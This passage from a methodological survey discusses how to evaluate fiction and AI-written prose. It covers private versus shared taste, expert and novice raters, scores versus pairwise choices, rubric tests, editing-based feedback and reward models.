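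In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rate the same images twice, a week apart. The women rated 100 abstract artworks for liking and 100 photographs of men's faces for attractiveness, on a seven-point scale. The researchers asked about half of them to follow their own taste and the other half to predict what people in general would like.

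Two rounds of ratings allow researchers to split the remainder in the intraclass correlation into two parts. Differences between works that all raters see are shared taste. Differences that one rater sees on both occasions, and others do not, are private taste. Whatever changes from one week to the next is noise. For the women who followed their own taste, the variances were:

| Source of variation | Artworks | Faces |
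|---|---|---|
| The work or face itself (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| A rater's stable response to particular works or faces (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| A rater's overall generosity | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Error (noise) | 0.653 | 0.480 |

Three small effects of the session made up the rest. To summarise the result, the team used the beholder index, which the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp had introduced in 2006:

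beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

For the artworks this is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or .74, and for the faces it is .36. So about three-quarters of the women's stable taste in abstract art was their own, compared with a little over a third of their stable taste in faces. A second version of the index also counts generosity as private taste, since someone who rates everything highly may really like everything more. It gives .79 for the artworks and .44 for the faces. An experimenter who only wants to know which works people prefer can use the first version.

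A simpler comparison leads to the same conclusion. Each woman rated the artworks twice, and her two sets of ratings correlated at .71 on average, while the ratings of two different women correlated at about .2. If the women had disagreed with one another mostly out of carelessness, they would have disagreed with themselves nearly as much. By contrast, when Kramer and colleagues asked students how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, students agreed with themselves at .87 and with one another at .79, so private taste can have had little effect on their ratings. Alpha for the artworks, however, was .92, which by itself might suggest that the women had much the same taste in art.

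In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) found a similar contrast when they recalculated results from an earlier experiment that correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The correlation was .31 for artworks, .60 for landscapes and .85 for faces. They also cite their earlier work on pop singing, where individual listeners agreed very little about which voices they liked, yet the average ratings of German and American listeners were highly correlated. Listeners can therefore share a small part of their taste, even across countries, though it predicts little about any one listener's ratings.

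The women who tried to predict other people's taste had limited success with art. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who followed their own taste at .98 for faces but only .64 for artworks. Asking judges to set aside their own preferences may therefore not help much when they do not know what others prefer.

The Vienna figures should not be applied directly to fiction. None of the women was an art expert, and the team had no good method for testing whether differences in the beholder index were statistically significant. The index also depends on which works are rated, because people have little to agree about when the works are similar, and this makes taste look more private. To limit this effect, the team chose artworks that had received a wide range of ratings in a trial.

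The term "private taste" is also too narrow, because the method measures any personal response that stays the same. A reader who misses the irony in a story will probably miss it again a week later, which is statistically indistinguishable from a considered preference for sincere stories. An experimenter who needs to tell the two apart has to ask raters for their reasons.

### From disagreement to a decision

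An experimenter preparing a reference standard for stories could use the following procedure:

1. Choose at least 30 works that vary clearly in quality, and recruit judges from each group of interest. Koo and Li suggest a minimum of three raters for a reliability study, but a comparison between groups usually needs more.
2. Have every judge score the works as in the Consensual Assessment Technique. A week or more later, have them score perhaps a third of the works again, without having told them beforehand that they would. Stories are probably easier to remember than abstract paintings, so a longer gap is safer.
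3. Within each group, estimate the variation due to the works, the judges' severity, their stable personal responses and noise. Report the reliability of one judge as well as that of the panel.
4. Correlate the average scores of the groups, and correct the result for unreliability as in the poem study.

Second ratings are for diagnosis, and only some works need them. Based on the Vienna figures, raising the reliability of the average rating to .90 would take about 39 people rating each artwork once, or about 33 people rating it twice. The second plan needs 66 ratings per artwork instead of 39, because asking the same person again reduces noise but not the effect of private taste. Each face would need only about nine people rating it once.

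When noise is the main problem, the right response is to average over more judges, and making the judging task easier may also help. Dumas and colleagues report that people judging answers to creativity tests agree more when they rate one answer at a time than when they give a single score to a batch.

When private taste accounts for a large share of raters' judgments, whether to average their ratings depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. The average is right for finding the story that a group likes best overall, but it is a poor target for a system meant to write for one particular reader. On the Vienna figures, even a perfectly measured average would correlate at only about .5 with one woman's stable taste in abstract art. An experimenter building a system for one reader should model readers individually.

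If the corrected correlation between groups is well below 1, the experimenter should keep a separate average for each group and decide in advance which one is the standard. Pooling the ratings lets the larger group set the standard.

Training the judges is the easiest remedy to misuse, because it can raise agreement without improving their judgment. Dumas and colleagues trained five research assistants to rate more than 10,000 children's answers for originality, and alpha was .844. Baer objects that clear enough instructions can virtually guarantee agreement, which then shows only that the judges can follow instructions. Judges told to score poems by counting metaphors, for example, would agree almost perfectly, but their scores wouldn't show which poem was best. Training makes sense when judges have misunderstood the task, or when the aim is to bring general readers closer to experts. In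 the second case, the trained readers should score works they have not seen before, and the experimenter should compare their scores with those of experts who never received the training.

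## Choosing raters: what experts see that general readers miss

The choice of raters can reverse an experiment's result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked two groups to compare passages by human writers with ones by AI models. Readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human prose, while general readers leaned towards the AI's. When the researchers trained a model on particular authors' books, both groups preferred its prose.

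### Imitating fifty authors

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and George Saunders, and described each one's style. The researchers then recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for creative writers. Each writer received 20 excerpts from an author's work, the description of the style, and an outline of a real passage by the author. The writer then wrote that passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words, for $75 and with no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts.

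Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions. The researchers paired each human excerpt with a model's version of the same passage and did not tell the judges who wrote which. The 28 writers were also the expert judges, but they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from an online recruitment service. The judges chose the better-written excerpt in some comparisons. In others, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

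For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list, cut the books into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They kept the passages that the writers had imitated out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

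The paper reports its results as odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours the AI and a figure below 1 favours the human writers. These ratios make the preferences look larger than they were because they divide the odds that readers chose an AI excerpt by the odds that they chose a human one. Since choosing one means rejecting the other, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI 58% of the time, for example, the odds are .58/.42 (1.38) for the AI and .42/.58 (0.72) for the human, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. The table shows each odds ratio with the share of judgments that favoured the AI.

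| Question and readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: experts | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Better written: general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Closer to the author's style: experts | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Closer to the author's style: general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models had only a prompt to work from, experts preferred the human writing nearly three times as often as the AI's, not the eight times that the ratio of 0.13 might suggest. The general readers preferred the AI's writing by a slight but statistically clear margin. The experts' change of mind about quality is also somewhat uncertain, because the confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from about 52% to 63%.

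Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was .41 among experts and .08 among general readers. Two experts would agree on roughly three-quarters of the pairs, and two general readers on little more than half. One general reader's choice is therefore almost useless for predicting another's, though thousands of choices together show a slight shared preference. The paper cites a New York Times quiz with a similar result, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

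The human writers were paid to imitate someone else, so the study does not show how AI compares with their best work in their own voices. Short passages also leave out most of what makes a plot work. In an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, one of the researchers was fairly confident that the result on style would extend to longer writing, but thought that keeping a whole book coherent would be a bigger challenge.

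### What the readers said

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the explanations that judges had to give for their choices. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed, was well organised or easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. One reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were unbearably long, although Wallace is famous for long sentences.

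Experts wrote more than general readers, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted the lines they had in mind. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the imagery contributed, and whether the tone seemed earned or put on. They also noticed the same things independently. Two experts rejected an imitation of Annie Ernaux because it explained the characters' discomfort at a smart restaurant instead of letting the scene show it. Two others singled out the same image of an enamel-blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

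The researchers chose those examples. The experts also earned more ($75 or $100 for ten comparisons, versus about $15 an hour for general readers in the larger study), which may explain some of the extra length. Still, an explanation that cites a line is useful to an experimenter because someone else can check it against the line.

A few weeks later, 21 of the writers agreed to be interviewed. Before the interview, each received 15 pairs of excerpts in which a judge had preferred the AI's. In ten, the losing excerpt was the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had been the judge. Many lost confidence in their taste. One worried that they had rewarded readability over anything more unusual, and another went back to their own work asking, "What is something that can't be mimicked?" Some who had thought they could recognise AI prose no longer trusted their ability to do it.

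This distress doesn't show that the writers had judged badly, because choosing the AI's excerpt was correct if it was better written. The interviews are also a poor guide to how often experts would revise their verdicts on a fair sample, since the researchers had shown the writers only cases in which the AI won.

### One set of experts, two papers

The two papers share the same 28 experts and the same design, so they don't independently confirm each other. Their general readers may overlap too. An earlier version of the larger study had 159 readers, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do (human) readers prefer AI writers?* (2025). The second paper had the same total, made up of 28 experts and 131 general readers.

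The papers also count preferences differently. Chakrabarty and Dhillon decided each pair by majority vote, and experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of the prompted pairs. Counting individual judgments instead gives about 73%. Both figures are correct, but a majority vote makes a moderate preference look stronger.

After fine-tuning, the smaller study found no significant difference between the groups. Experts preferred the AI in 62.2% of pairs and general readers in 68.9%. The larger study found a significant difference on quality, with experts preferring the AI 58% of the time and general readers 70% (p far below .001). These results are compatible because the smaller study had only 90 majority verdicts from each group and could easily have missed a gap of 12 percentage points. The larger study is more reliable, and it indicates that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between experts and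 general readers without closing it.

### Newer models

The models in both papers date from 2024, and writing models have improved since. Most tests of 2026 models address other questions. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) report that a model they trained on about 6,000 public-domain books wrote better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This fits the earlier finding that training on books helps, but the team works for Pageshift Entertainment, which built the model. Surge AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, uses professional writers as judges for *Hemingway-bench*, and they ranked Claude Fable 5 first. The leaderboard only ranks models against one another, so it cannot show whether experts still prefer human prose.

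Some of the old weaknesses seem to remain. Zierstek and colleagues observe that stories by general-purpose assistants still tend to explain characters' motives too much, the fault experts found in the Ernaux imitation. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports that known weaknesses of AI fiction persist in newer models, but adds that one model can produce markedly different fiction depending on the prompt and how people use it. Recent models also still have recognisable habits. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), the best model at identifying writers, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 59.9% when the writers were 34 AI models. A human expert may not notice the same habits.

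The preference figures for prompted models describe 2024 and should not be quoted as the current standing of AI prose. They also show that two groups of raters can judge the same pairs and reach opposite verdicts, and this finding is more durable. An experimenter working with a current model needs to measure the gap between the groups again.

### When students come close to experts

General readers do not always differ so sharply from experts. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), Kaufman, Baer and Cole asked college students to pick one of two titles, "2305" or "execution", and write a story in ten minutes. Ten published writers, most with graduate degrees in writing or English, and 106 other students rated 203 of the stories for creativity. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .71, compared with .22 in the study of poems a year earlier. Correcting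 for noise in the averages, as before, raises the .71 to about .77.

The students agreed with one another no more about stories than about poems. A single student's ratings had a reliability of only about .10, compared with .55 for a single expert's. But what little the students agreed on was much closer to the experts' view for stories than for poems. Kaufman and colleagues suggest this is because more students read fiction than poetry.

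They set two conditions for replacing experts with novices. The novices must agree well enough among themselves, and their average ratings must correlate with the experts' at about .90 if the scores of individual works matter. A lower correlation is enough for comparing groups of works, such as stories written under two sets of instructions. The 106 students met the first condition but not the second. Ten students would have met neither, and their average ratings would have correlated with the experts' at only about .54.

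The students' success in judging stories may depend on which stories they read. Pieces that students write in ten minutes probably range from careless to accomplished, and most readers can tell those apart. The imitations of famous authors were closer in competence, and the AI versions differed from the human ones in ways that one group liked and the other did not. Good results on student stories therefore do not show that a panel is qualified to compare human with AI prose.

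### Raters with some training

People who know an art but have no standing in it yet fall between novices and experts. Kaufman and Baer (2012) call them quasi-experts in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, a review of research on who can judge creativity. They give a graduate student in art as an example, so some of the MFA writers might count as quasi-experts too.

Such raters can come very close to experts. The gifted teenagers mentioned earlier were eight high-school students on a summer writing programme that accepted one applicant in ten. In *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?*, Kaufman, Gentile and Baer compared their ratings with those of 13 experts, who were teachers, psychologists or published writers. The teenagers agreed most with the writers, with correlations of .80 for poems and .74 for stories. After correction for noise, their overall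 correlation with the experts is above .90 for both. The pieces came from schoolchildren across the United States, so they probably varied widely, which makes agreement easier.

Training can also be brief. Kaufman and Baer describe an experiment in which five people with a background in psychology looked at drawings from an earlier study and the scores experts had given them. Their ratings of 20 new drawings then correlated with those of five artists at .87 for quality of drawing and .90 for overall creativity. The experiment had no untrained group, so these people might have matched the artists without training. Kaufman and Baer also doubt that training on one kind of work would carry over to another, such as from haiku to sonnets.

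Film ratings suggest that judgment changes gradually with experience. In another study that Kaufman and Baer describe, college students rated 680 films. Their scores correlated at .43 with professional critics' scores and at .65 with those on websites where anyone can rate films. The website scores correlated with the critics' at .72. People who rate films online probably include many enthusiasts, which would explain why their scores agree more with each group's than the students' and critics' scores agree with each other.

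### Art and design

Training in art does not always make raters agree more. In *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020), 50 art history students and 50 psychology students rated three abstract artworks, along with lines and colours taken from them, on 14 scales such as warm to cold and dislike to like. They rated everything twice so that the researchers could separate private from shared taste. The art history students averaged 15.5 on a test of art knowledge, against 5.2 for the psychology students, but they did not consistently agree with one another more than the psychology students did.

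For liking, for example, private taste made up 81% of the art history students' stable judgments of the whole artworks and 91% of the psychology students'. For how warm or cold the works looked, the shares were 37% and 31%. The team could not test whether such differences were statistically significant. The study also used only three artworks, and Specker and colleagues point out that artists or designers might respond differently from art history students. Most of the scales covered the impression a picture made, and none covered how good it was. Still, the study shows that an experimenter cannot assume a trained panel will agree.

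Other work on painting suggests that the gap between experts and novices depends on the kind of picture. Kaufman and Baer report that experts, quasi-experts and novices tended to agree about some figurative paintings. Experts and novices differed widely in how much they liked abstract paintings, with quasi-experts in between.

In a comparison by Lee, Lee and Youn (2005), professional flower designers and undergraduates rated flower arrangements. The designers agreed with one another more than the students did. Differences between the arrangements also accounted for twice as much of the variation in the designers' ratings as in the students', which suggests that the students were worse at telling the arrangements apart. However, flower arrangements are mainly for looking at. People who use a building or an app know things that its designer may not, such as which door they try first, so their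 disagreement with an expert may reflect information the expert lacks.

Experts also agreed more than the public when rating comedy. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists an agreement score of .40 for seven joke writers who rated 80 jokes, and .12 for members of the public who rated 10,000 texts for funniness. The two groups rated different texts, so the contrast is only suggestive.

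### Quality, machine habits or a shared education

The experts may have preferred human prose because they saw real faults in the machine text that general readers missed. Or they may have recognised a chatbot's habits and marked the text down for them, and agreed with one another because they had trained in similar programmes and learned to admire the same things. An experimenter needs to know which, because a panel that mainly recognises machines is a poor standard of quality. A weak judge could match the panel's ratings by learning a list of chatbot habits, and a model could get good ratings by avoiding those habits.

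Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested the excerpts with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, experts' odds of choosing an excerpt fell by a factor of about 7.5 as its Pangram score went from lowest to highest. This is close to the overall effect of AI authorship, where the odds ratio of 0.13 means that experts' odds of choosing an AI excerpt were lower by a factor of 7.7. Pangram separated the prompted excerpts from the human ones almost perfectly, so its score added little information beyond whether a human or AI had written the text. The result therefore can't establish whether experts were penalising signs of AI or some other difference between the two groups of excerpts.

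The researchers also measured features of the prose and found that the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. Three features together accounted for about a quarter. This fits either explanation, because a cliché is both a sign of machine writing and a fault.

In the interviews, one writer said "you want to always be picking the person", which supports the idea that experts penalise AI writing when they recognise it. But recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts' agreement on quality rose from a kappa of .41 to .67 after fine-tuning had removed most of what Pangram could detect. If they had been agreeing mainly about which excerpt came from a machine, their agreement should have fallen. Part of the rise may come from the design, because each fine-tuned excerpt appeared in three pairs, and an unusually good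 or bad one would have produced agreement in all three.

A shared education is harder to rule out. The experts who judged the human excerpts had also written them, so they were comparing AI prose with the work of people trained like themselves. In the interviews, one said that the MFA makes students write in "this very specific and sort of odd way", and another saw little difference between AI's homogenising effect and that of MFA programmes. The experts' later preference for fine-tuned prose does not refute this, because those models had learned from acclaimed literary authors, whom writing students often imitate. The agreement between gifted teenagers and published writers has a similar weakness, because the programme selected the teenagers by their writing and may have favoured those who already shared its judges' taste.

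On balance, the experts were responding to something in the prose beyond signs of a machine. It may have been quality or a taste they had acquired together, and a better design could help to settle which. The experimenter could add pairs in which both excerpts are by humans, or both by the same model, so that spotting the machine doesn't help. A second panel from a different tradition, such as editors of crime fiction or critics trained outside the United States, could judge the same pairs. If the two panels agreed on the added pairs, machine habits and the taste of one kind of programme would both be unlikely explanations.

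### Qualifying and calibrating a panel

Raters' qualifications should fit the work they judge. Kaufman and Baer note that Pulitzer jurors would not be ideal judges of poems by nine-year-olds, and that a specialist in haiku may not be the best judge of sonnets. For AI-written short stories, suitable judges might be people who have published or edited short fiction in the same genre. The experimenter should choose judges from several backgrounds. Unlike in the imitation study, they should not be the people who wrote the human entries.

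Credentials are not enough to identify reliable raters. In a study of children's musical compositions that Kaufman and Baer review, three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings, although music teachers and theorists agreed well. Surge AI recruits experienced writers but also requires strong past scores, both for their own writing and for evaluating other people's. An experimenter can similarly screen candidates with a short trial of perhaps 20 pairs, including some with a planted flaw and some that an independent panel has already decided by a wide margin. Repeating a few pairs later in reverse order would show whether a candidate gives the same verdict twice. The experimenter should exclude people who miss obvious faults or contradict themselves, but excluding people for unusual taste would create a panel that agrees only because it was selected for agreement.

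Judges should give a brief explanation with each choice and quote the text. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon used the explanations to find general readers who were choosing at random. They also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had AI write their explanations. After all the verdicts are in, the experimenter can ask judges which works they think AI wrote. If judges consistently reject the works they attribute to AI, including those that humans wrote, suspicion of AI is affecting their verdicts.

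The number of judges needed depends on how reliable one judge is. Based on the figures from the student stories, averaging the ratings of about eight experts would give a reliability of .90. The imitation study paid experts $7.50 for each quality comparison, so at that rate eight experts would cost about $60 per story. Stories closer in quality would need more judges. The average rating from about 78 students would be just as reliable, but it would still only partly match the experts' judgment.

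Only raters who are standing in for experts should be calibrated, meaning shown examples with the scores they ought to give. Kaufman and Baer warn against calibrating experts, because the experimenter's opinions would then replace theirs. The substitutes should learn from examples that experts have scored, then rate new works that an untrained group also rates, to show whether the training made any difference. If the trained group's average correlates with the experts' at about .90, the group can score individual stories. If the correlation is only .70 or so, the group may still be good enough to compare two large sets of stories, provided that neither set has a feature, such as AI authorship, that the trained raters and the experts are known to value differently.

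## Choosing the form of the judgment

Once an experimenter has recruited judges, the next decision is what to ask them for. The same judge may reach different verdicts on the same work depending on the question. Here is an invented example, a complete story in four sentences:

> Every Sunday Marta lays two places and cuts her husband's meat small, as she did in his last year. This Sunday her son comes to dinner and sits down in front of it. Marta feels a wave of grief wash over her, mixed with hope for the future. Her son eats all of it, piece by small piece.

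An editor who reads Marta's story on its own gives it 5 out of 10, because the third sentence explains feelings the reader has already understood. The same editor gives 6 to a tidy, predictable story about a widower who finds an old letter, because nothing in it is wrong. If the experimenter asks which of the two is better, the editor picks Marta's story for its last line. If the experimenter asks for an edit, the editor deletes only the third sentence and would then give the story 8. An experimenter who had collected only the scores would have ranked the duller story higher.

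Real judges are inconsistent in much the same way. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters scored AI-written answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or two side by side. The two methods gave different verdicts on 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to raters attending to different qualities when they can see an alternative.

| Form | Cost | What the experimenter learns | Typical failure |
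|---|---|---|---|
| Score | One reading per work | Roughly how good each work is | Judges use the scale differently, and many works tie |
| Choice between two works | Two readings per verdict, and many possible pairs | Which work is better, even if the difference is small | Both works may be bad |
| Pass/fail tests | One reading and an answer to each test | Which qualities a work has | The list suits some kinds of work better than others |
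| Marked passages | Close reading | Where the faults are | Judges name the same fault differently, and cannot mark what is missing |
| Edit | Close reading and rewriting by a skilled writer | What a better version looks like | Editors mend sentences more readily than plots |
| Written criticism | Writing time, then someone's time to sort the comments | Reasons, including unexpected ones | Comments are hard to count or compare |

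### Scores and choices

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that scoring works usually takes less work than choosing between them. A set of n works contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the crowd workers in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) had to make 45 choices to compare ten paintings, whereas they could rate each painting once.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured what experimenters gain from the extra work of comparing pairs. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. They both scored the paintings and chose between pairs of them on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert gave 250 scores and made 3,060 choices, which covered about half the possible pairs.

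The team turned each expert's choices into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged .795 for choices and .697 for scores. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. It persisted when the team used equal numbers of choices and scores, so it was not simply a result of the experts having made more choices than scores.

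Asking judges to choose rather than score avoids the problem that they use a scale differently. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu asked 18 writers to score AI-written paragraphs from 1 to 10. One writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. The researchers adjusted each writer's scores to a common average and spread, which is a standard remedy. But the writers had mostly scored different paragraphs, so if one writer received a weaker batch, the adjustment would hide the difference in quality.

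Choices have a different weakness, which is easiest to see in the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning choices into a ranking. It gives each work a hidden quality, q, and assumes that:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(qA − qB))

If A's quality is 1 point higher than B's, judges choose A about 73% of the time. If it is 4 points higher, they choose A 98% of the time, so the experimenter learns almost nothing by asking. The value of a choice therefore depends heavily on which works the experimenter pairs. The formula uses only the difference between the two qualities, so if every story in a set became worse by the same amount, the choices would stay the same.

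Scores can supply the absolute level that a ranking lacks. Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose scores the experts nearly agreed on as fixed points to place the ranking from the choices on the same five-point scale. Two ways of calculating the final scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 without them.

According to *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), choosing between works is more efficient than scoring them when they are close in quality. Two good stories may both get 4 out of 5 from every judge, in which case more scores will not separate them. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a simple setting in which a mixture of scores and choices is more accurate than either alone on the same budget. An experimenter could therefore have judges score every story once, then choose only between stories with similar scores.

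Choices can also have their own biases. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that AI judges can favour a work because of its position or length, and can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the position bias. Zhao and colleagues allowed judges to call a tie so that they didn't have to invent a preference, but a tie between two good stories looks the same as a tie between two bad ones.

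### Pass/fail tests

A single verdict does not show what is good or bad about a story. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, recommend that researchers develop measures of individual narrative features instead of one general measure of quality.

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing takes this approach. It is modeled on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which score people's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration on tasks such as inventing unusual uses for objects. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapted these four headings to finished stories. Eight experts, including professors of creative writing and a screenwriter, proposed 126 ways to judge a story, which the researchers grouped into 14 yes-or-no questions. One question is "Does the story operate at multiple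 'levels' of meaning (surface and subtext)?" Another is whether the parts of the story form a unified, engaging and satisfying whole.

To try out the tests, the researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and had three language models each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. That made 48 stories of about 1,400 words. Ten new experts judged them, with three experts per story, without knowing who had written them. They answered all 14 questions about each story and gave a reason for every answer. Judging a story took each expert about half an hour and cost $20 per expert.

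The experts' agreement on individual tests was modest. Kappa averaged .41 and ranged from .66 for the question about subtext to .27 for the one about a unified whole. The wording may explain part of that difference, because the second question combines three qualities, and a story can be unified but dull.

The experts agreed better on how many tests a story passed. Their totals correlated at .69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend giving all 14 tests together and counting the passes. But agreement is easier when stories differ widely, as these did. The *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 tests on average and the AI stories between one and four. The researchers also did not check whether the tests overlap, so a story may pass two of them because of a single strength.

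The trial tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. These models are old, so their low pass rates, from 9% to 30%, don't show how well current models would do.

A good story can fail a test. Even the *New Yorker* stories failed the test of character development 39% of the time. The researchers also warn that the experts' background in literary fiction may have given the tests a Western, highbrow bias. One test checks for diverse perspectives, which puts a story told from a single point of view at a disadvantage. Another checks for innovation in form, though a writer can be inventive within a traditional form. An experimenter working on folk tales or crime fiction should ask experts in those genres to write the questions.

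### Marked passages and edits

An editor can also point to the words that are wrong and change them. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, eight trained writers began by editing 200 AI-written paragraphs and naming each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven. A group of 18 writers, three of them from the first stage, then used those labels to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They made 8,035 edits:

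| Fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense together | About 17% |

The writers used the label "other" only ten times. This suggests that the list covers most faults in a paragraph, though the researchers had trained the writers to use the list. It cannot cover faults that appear only over a whole story, such as a plot that never develops.

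Each batch of 25 paragraphs took about three hours and cost $100. A paragraph of about 200 words therefore took about seven minutes and cost $4, which is somewhat more per word than the 14 tests cost.

Writers agreed more about where a paragraph went wrong than about why. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they marked was .57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to .23 when the label for the problem also had to match. In one paragraph, all three objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called this a cliché, but one shortened it to "The numbers stared back" and the other replaced it with an image of numbers racing upwards. The third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Both labels were reasonable, because readers can do without a worn-out comparison. Counting only matching labels would have missed most of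 the writers' agreement.

To check whether the edits improved the text, Chakrabarty and colleagues had 12 of the writers rank three versions of a paragraph: the original, one edited by another writer and one edited by an AI model. Across 600 rankings, the writer-edited version came first 65% of the time and the original came last 60%. The judges came from the same group as the editors, so the result shows that the group shared a standard but is weaker evidence of what other readers would prefer.

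The ranking also gives some idea of how much it helps when a writer marks faulty passages but doesn't rewrite them. The AI model rewrote passages that a writer had marked in half the paragraphs, and found the faults itself in the other half. Its versions had an average rank of 1.99 in both halves. The comparison is rough because the two halves used different paragraphs, but the model apparently needed more help with fixing faults than with finding them.

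Edits can also be used to train a reward model. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, did this with a thousand edited paragraphs, assuming that each edited version was better than the original. Each paragraph supplied four training examples. Two showed both versions together, once in each order, with the edited one as the right answer. The other two showed each version alone, with the editor's score for it from 1 to 10. On new texts, the reward model's preferences matched those of nine experienced writers 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores for two texts differed by more than a point.

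The paragraphs in a pair like this differ only by the editor's changes. Two separately written paragraphs may differ in dozens of ways, and both may be poor, so we learn little about what to improve from a choice between them. But a model can learn only from the changes that editors made. In these paragraphs, 74% of the edits replaced words with others of roughly similar length and only 8% were substantial additions, so the data have many examples of better phrasing but few of adding what a paragraph lacked. The editors also scored their own revisions, which may have inflated the gain.

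### Written criticism

Critics can describe faults that nobody thought to list. After judging the stories in *Art or Artifice?*, some experts volunteered that the AI stories brought in characters or monsters that soon vanished without consequence. One noticed endings that kept widening until they were about the community and the world rather than the characters.

The experts' reasons also show how much information a yes or no leaves out. Stories failed the question about a unified whole because of contradictory details, undeveloped plots, jumps in time or clichés, so two experts who both answered no may have had different complaints.

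Reading 2,016 reasons is slow, so the researchers had GPT-4 group them into themes and then checked the result themselves. Agreement is also hard to measure from criticism. If one critic praises the dialogue and another objects to the ending, they may still agree completely about the story, but the experimenter can find out only by asking each about the other's point. Criticism therefore works best alongside a score or a choice.

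### What a rubric can carry

The 14 tests are a rubric, and a rubric works only if the people or models applying it understand the criteria as the authors intended. The researchers behind *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* tested how well one language model could convey a criterion to another:

1. They took a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and searched for the wording that conveyed it best.
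2. One model followed that wording and labeled a set of texts yes or no.
3. A second model saw 30 of the labeled texts, but not the wording, and wrote the rule that it thought had produced the labels.
4. The first model applied this reconstructed rule to texts that the second had not seen.
5. The researchers measured how much the new labels revealed about the labels from the original wording. They called this recovery.

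As a ceiling, they used rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They then repeated the test with 14 models of different sizes on 1,270 criteria from eight fields, including humour, creative writing and peer review, and fitted a curve to show how recovery changed with model capability.

| Recovery in more capable models | Number of criteria | What was most typical of the group | Example |
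|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the ceiling | 321 | Patterns in one part of a text | A joke's setup and punchline |
| Was still rising | 884 | The structure of a whole text | Consistent rules in an invented world |
| Levelled off below the ceiling | 65 | Identity and social groups | A comedian's distinctive voice |

The typical kinds make up only about a quarter to a third of each group. "Still rising" is also a forecast, because some of those 884 criteria may level off in models larger than the ones in the study, which had at most 73 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

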